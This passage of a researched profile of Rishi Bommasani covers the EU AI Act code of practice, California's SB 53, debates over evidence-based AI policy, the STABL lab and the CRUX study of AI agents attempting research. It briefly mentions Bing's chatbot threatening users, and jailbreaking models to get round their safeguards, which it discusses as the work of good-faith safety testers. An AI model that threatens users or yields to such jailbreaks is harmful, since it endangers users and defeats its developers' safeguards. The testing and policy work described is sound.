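His group had also tried to shape the rules. In December 2023 he, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Daniel Ho, Marietje Schaake and Liang proposed two tiers, with stricter duties for models that had a large effect on the market. The final Act has two tiers, but by default it places models in the stricter one if their training used more than 10^25 operations. The number of users is only an alternative criterion. Spain's November proposal had already included extra duties for "high-impact" models, so the tiers are weak evidence of Stanford's influence. The Act also omitted two of the group's requests: access for independent testers and a system for people outside the companies to report harm.

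Biden's order used the name when it directed officials to study "dual-use foundation models", the class of models that NTIA examined. The US government has since rescinded the order.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which Bommasani helped to write. On his website he calls himself an "independent expert chair" of the code, but the European Commission's list of 30 September 2024, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), names him "Vice Chair (Transparency)" of Working Group 1. The Spanish AI researcher Nuria Oliver was the co-chair for transparency. The first draft, signed by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, and the finished chapter also list him as vice-chair. The Commission headed its list "Meet the Chairs", which may explain his looser description. He also told Stanford HAI that the Commission had appointed him to oversee the Act's implementation,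 but his task was to help draft the code. The EU's AI Office supervises companies under the Act.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025, about three months later than planned. Bommasani and Oliver were responsible for the transparency chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to keep a record of each model, including its design, size, licence and distribution methods, and to keep old versions of the record for ten years. If a business building on the model needs more information to understand it or comply with the law, the company should normally provide that information within 14 days.

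Companies have to make little of this information public. They must publish a contact address, and the code encourages them to consider publishing more. They give the AI Office the information meant for it only on request, and recipients must keep trade secrets confidential. This differs sharply from the index, which gives credit for public disclosure, but the drafters had to follow the Act. In 2024, Bommasani and his colleagues had counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act, and only one, a summary of the training data, obliged companies to inform the public.

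The code is voluntary, but the European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must meet the transparency rules in another way.

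### California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. These three led the working group, and Bommasani and Scott Singer of Carnegie were its lead writers. The description of Bommasani on his website as "the lead author" leaves out Singer and can obscure who was in charge.

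*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles without arguing for or against any particular bill. It draws on the International AI Safety Report, which was led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-written by Bommasani, to describe the state of the science. It uses the Transparency Index to show where companies disclosed least. In 2024 the average company earned 32% of the available points for disclosing the sources of its data and 15% for disclosing its models' effects after release.

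The group mainly recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models and outsiders would be able to check what they published. It wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent testers, who could face bans or lawsuits under some companies' terms of service. It also proposed a system for reporting harm after a model's release, like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine side effects.

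The writers considered the objection that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and change nothing. They replied that public information lets journalists, researchers and campaigners put pressure on companies, and that governments should plan how to use that information. By that reasoning, the EU's largely private disclosures would probably do less to hold companies to account.

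Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It follows the report on several points but not on all of them:

| Subject | The report's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks, safeguards and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
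| Whistleblowers | Clear protection, perhaps for contractors too | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Harm after release | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public may |
| Independent testers | Legal safe harbour | No safe harbour, but large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
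| Data sources and later use | Publish more about both | No general duty to publish either |
| Which companies to cover | Choose thresholds to fit the law's purpose | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as a kind of "foundation model", so the Stanford name is now part of California law.

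The claim that the report led to this law is partly right. When state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the bill only declared an intent to legislate on frontier models. In late February, a few weeks before the working group released its draft, he added protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing facilities. In July, after the final report, he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and he credited the group's recommendations. Some of these ideas were older, since the vetoed SB 1047 had also sought more openness about safety. The report helped turn a narrow bill into the first US law aimed specifically at developers of frontier models. Bommasani's claim that it led to "laws", in the plural, is harder to justify. New York adopted its own law in December 2025, but legislators there were already considering a bill with similar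 aims when Bommasani and Singer wrote their report, which mentions it.

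## What does he do now, what does he argue, and how has he been recognised?

Bommasani stayed at Stanford after his doctorate. His profile on HAI's website lists him as a senior research scholar and policy fellow. Other profiles are out of date. His page at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute describes him as someone who "is completing a PhD", and an old home page of his own lists him as a third-year doctoral student.

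At HAI, he helps answer the US government's requests for advice. In March 2025 he and six colleagues urged the White House science office to promote open scientific innovation and base AI policy on evidence. That December he joined Fei-Fei Li and others in asking the office to support "team science", a new model of university research for discoveries made with AI.

### What should count as evidence

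In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a paper in *Science* on how evidence should inform AI policy. He was the first author, and his co-authors included Li, Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer from the California report. He told Stanford HAI that the paper was a "nice capstone" to his work on governance.

The authors began with the problem that fields disagree about what counts as evidence. Health officials generally want randomised trials or observations of what has happened to people, whereas economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Bommasani said in the interview that AI needs a standard that balances real-world data with theory.

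Someone also has to apply the standard. Medicine has GRADE, a formal system for rating how far doctors can trust a body of evidence, but AI has nothing as mature. The closest equivalent the authors found was the International AI Safety Report, whose 96 experts chose sources for their originality, influence and openness about methods and limitations. According to the report, AI was already causing some harms by early 2025, including scams, sexual images made without consent, and privacy violations. There was only partial evidence for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems, and experts' predictions about these risks differed widely.

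Bommasani and his co-authors wanted governments to write rules that would produce the missing evidence. Most of their proposals match those in the California report, but some are more detailed. For example, they proposed that when outsiders test a model before its release, the testers and the company should disclose whether the company paid the testers, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.

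They also explained why testers need legal protection. To find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, a tester often has to "jailbreak" it, or get around its safeguards, which breaks the usual terms of service. The proposed safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from legal liability if they followed set rules of conduct and disclosed flaws responsibly. US law already has similar provisions for cybersecurity research. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for AI testing, and Bommasani had co-written a paper on the subject, led by Shayne Longpre.

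Some of the recommended defences do not depend on settling how dangerous AI is. Someone who used a model to design a biological weapon would still have to buy the materials, so governments could tighten controls on the companies that sell them. These controls would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The authors asked policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper he wrote alone, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, lead this work.

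### The risk of waiting

In an earlier statement, published in 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors had written that if governments pursued "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". This had already drawn a strong objection from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can delay the rules that would supply the evidence.

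They argued that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to reveal, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers focus on harms that are easy to measure. There may also be no evidence of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The authors added that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

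Their solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as when a food regulator bans an ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, as when the regulator requires a nutrition label. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process measures, such as registering models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

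They also called the 2024 statement's four milestones for researchers and policymakers "unworkably vague", and pointed out that five of the statement's authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The *Science* paper lists outside positions for ten of its authors, including three of those five.

By then the two groups held similar views. Both wanted more testing, more public documentation and better reporting of harm. In *Science*, Bommasani and his co-authors did not repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard. They cited the paper by Casper and colleagues, who had thanked Bommasani for discussions, and gave the same warning about tobacco and fossil fuels.

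They still differed on how to decide which companies a rule covers. Bommasani's group warned against relying entirely on the computing power or money spent on training a model. Casper and colleagues accepted such thresholds for process rules, because a mistake would only mean some extra paperwork for a company. Neither paper settles the harder problem of how to respond to a grave danger while the evidence is still coming in. The *Science* authors suggested "if-then" plans, in which governments agree in advance how they would respond to particular evidence, but left the details to future work. Any serious disagreement would probably be over those details, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

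### Markets as an alternative to regulation

Bommasani does not think regulation is always the best tool. He told Stanford HAI in 2025 that changing companies' incentives "might be preferable" in the United States, where technology firms are used to little government intervention. Markets can adapt faster than government, and incentives can outlast a change of president. Policy can be fragile, as the rescinding of Biden's AI order shows.

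He gave no example of an incentive that would work. His own Transparency Index is one attempt, since a public ranking gives companies a reason to disclose more. But companies were much less willing to submit reports in 2025 than the year before. He also said that few policy ideas had been put into practice, and added, "I have no idea if we're making language models safer."

### STABL

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for their work at Princeton and their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). The two had been writing to the US government with Bommasani since June 2023, when all three signed a comment on AI accountability.

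The founders stated their outlook in four theses. They believe that advanced AI could transform society and bring broad benefits, but that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace more than the technology will. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They want many defences against AI's risks, including alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences.

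The thesis about pace comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They called AI "normal" to reject the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species, not to suggest that it was unimportant. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarised one of their reasons. A self-driving car or a program that books travel has to learn from mistakes in the real world. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

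STABL's founders placed themselves on a chart. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the obstacles. Technological determinists, at the top left, expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The founders put many AI chief executives here, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The founders put STABL at the top right and acknowledged that other organisations are there too.

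They use medicine to explain the difference. A determinist may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle but ask whether it can be reduced, for instance by doing more drug testing on computers or by reforming the regulators.

The chart is a useful summary of the founders' position but a weak argument for it, because most people in AI policy would say they take both the technology and its obstacles seriously. The lab will stand out only if it makes predictions or proposals that the other camps would reject.

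Published responses to STABL have been few and mild. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), the consultant Mark Neely welcomed its approach but raised the objection that organisations that redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. He answered that doing nothing is not neutral, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits. That is a reason to start early, but it does not establish which safeguards a drug regulator could safely drop.

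Casper and colleagues raised a stronger objection before the lab existed, criticising Narayanan and Kapoor for arguing that governments should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk. STABL's interest in resilience partly answers this objection, since a society can prepare for cyberattacks or epidemics without knowing how likely AI is to cause them. Resilience is less help against a danger that would leave no chance to recover.

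### Can AI agents do research?

STABL has four research directions. The first is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The others are the benefits and harms of AI in use, its disruption of labour markets, and ways to make society more resilient and its institutions stronger. Self-improvement matters to the founders' whole position because AI that rapidly improved itself would be the hardest test of their belief in slow change.

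The lab plans to study this through CRUX, an existing project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out many steps by itself. In the first CRUX experiment, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, as it had been asked to do.

Research proved harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) was released in July and revised in August. It tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about measuring and controlling personality traits in language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.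 For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper. The original authors then graded it as if reviewing it for a conference.

| | Personality traits | Predictions from tables |
|---|---|---|
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Early exploration | Stopped after 5 hours of a planned 42 | Dropped six approaches within 14 hours |
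| Model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, agent's paper and original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they gave them up after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting negative results. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added qualifications instead of trying something new. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked a success.

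To check that the model or its software had not caused the mistakes, the team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made many of the same ones but managed its budget differently, spending all of it in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to submit something, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The study's core team disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent, and published the reviews so that others could check their reading. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the title of their plain-language account, is a broad claim for this evidence. The experiment describes how two agents failed more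 convincingly than it estimates how often agents fail.

The CRUX finding is also limited to models from the middle of 2026. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. In November, Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That fits the CRUX finding, but the tasks were different, so it does not show how the newer models would do on the two research questions. Earlier tests also suggest that agents struggle with long projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes agents from 2024 and 2025 that beat human experts at AI research tasks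 under short time limits but lost to them under long ones.

Bommasani had a small part in the CRUX study. He was one of 24 authors, and he commented on the text and the interpretation of the results. The study predates STABL. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded it, and OpenAI supplied credits for the test of its model.

### Honours and authorship

Two fellowships supported Bommasani's doctorate, the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship and Stanford's Lieberman Fellowship. His website also lists five awards from one journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Three of them went to surveys that other people led, and he had a leading role in the other two papers:

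| Work | Year listed | Award | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of abilities that emerge in large language models | 2022 | Outstanding survey paper | Co-author; Jason Wei was first author |
| HELM | 2023 | Best paper | Joint lead with Liang and Lee |
| 2023 Transparency Index | 2024 | Outstanding paper | Joint lead with Klyman |
| Guide to tools for developing models responsibly | 2024 | Outstanding survey paper | Co-author; Longpre and Biderman led |
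| Survey of reliable and responsible foundation models | 2025 | Outstanding survey paper | Co-author; Xinyu Yang was first author |

The International Conference on Machine Learning also chose two of his papers for talks in 2024, an honour given to the top 1.5% of papers, according to his website. He and Kapoor led the paper on open models, and Longpre led the one on a safe harbour for testers.

He is first author of the 2020 paper on word vectors, the foundation models report, *Picking on the Same Person* and the *Science* paper. He co-led the study of commercial systems with Connor Toups and the 2024 Transparency Index with Klyman. He was one of dozens of writers who worked on the International AI Safety Report under Bengio.
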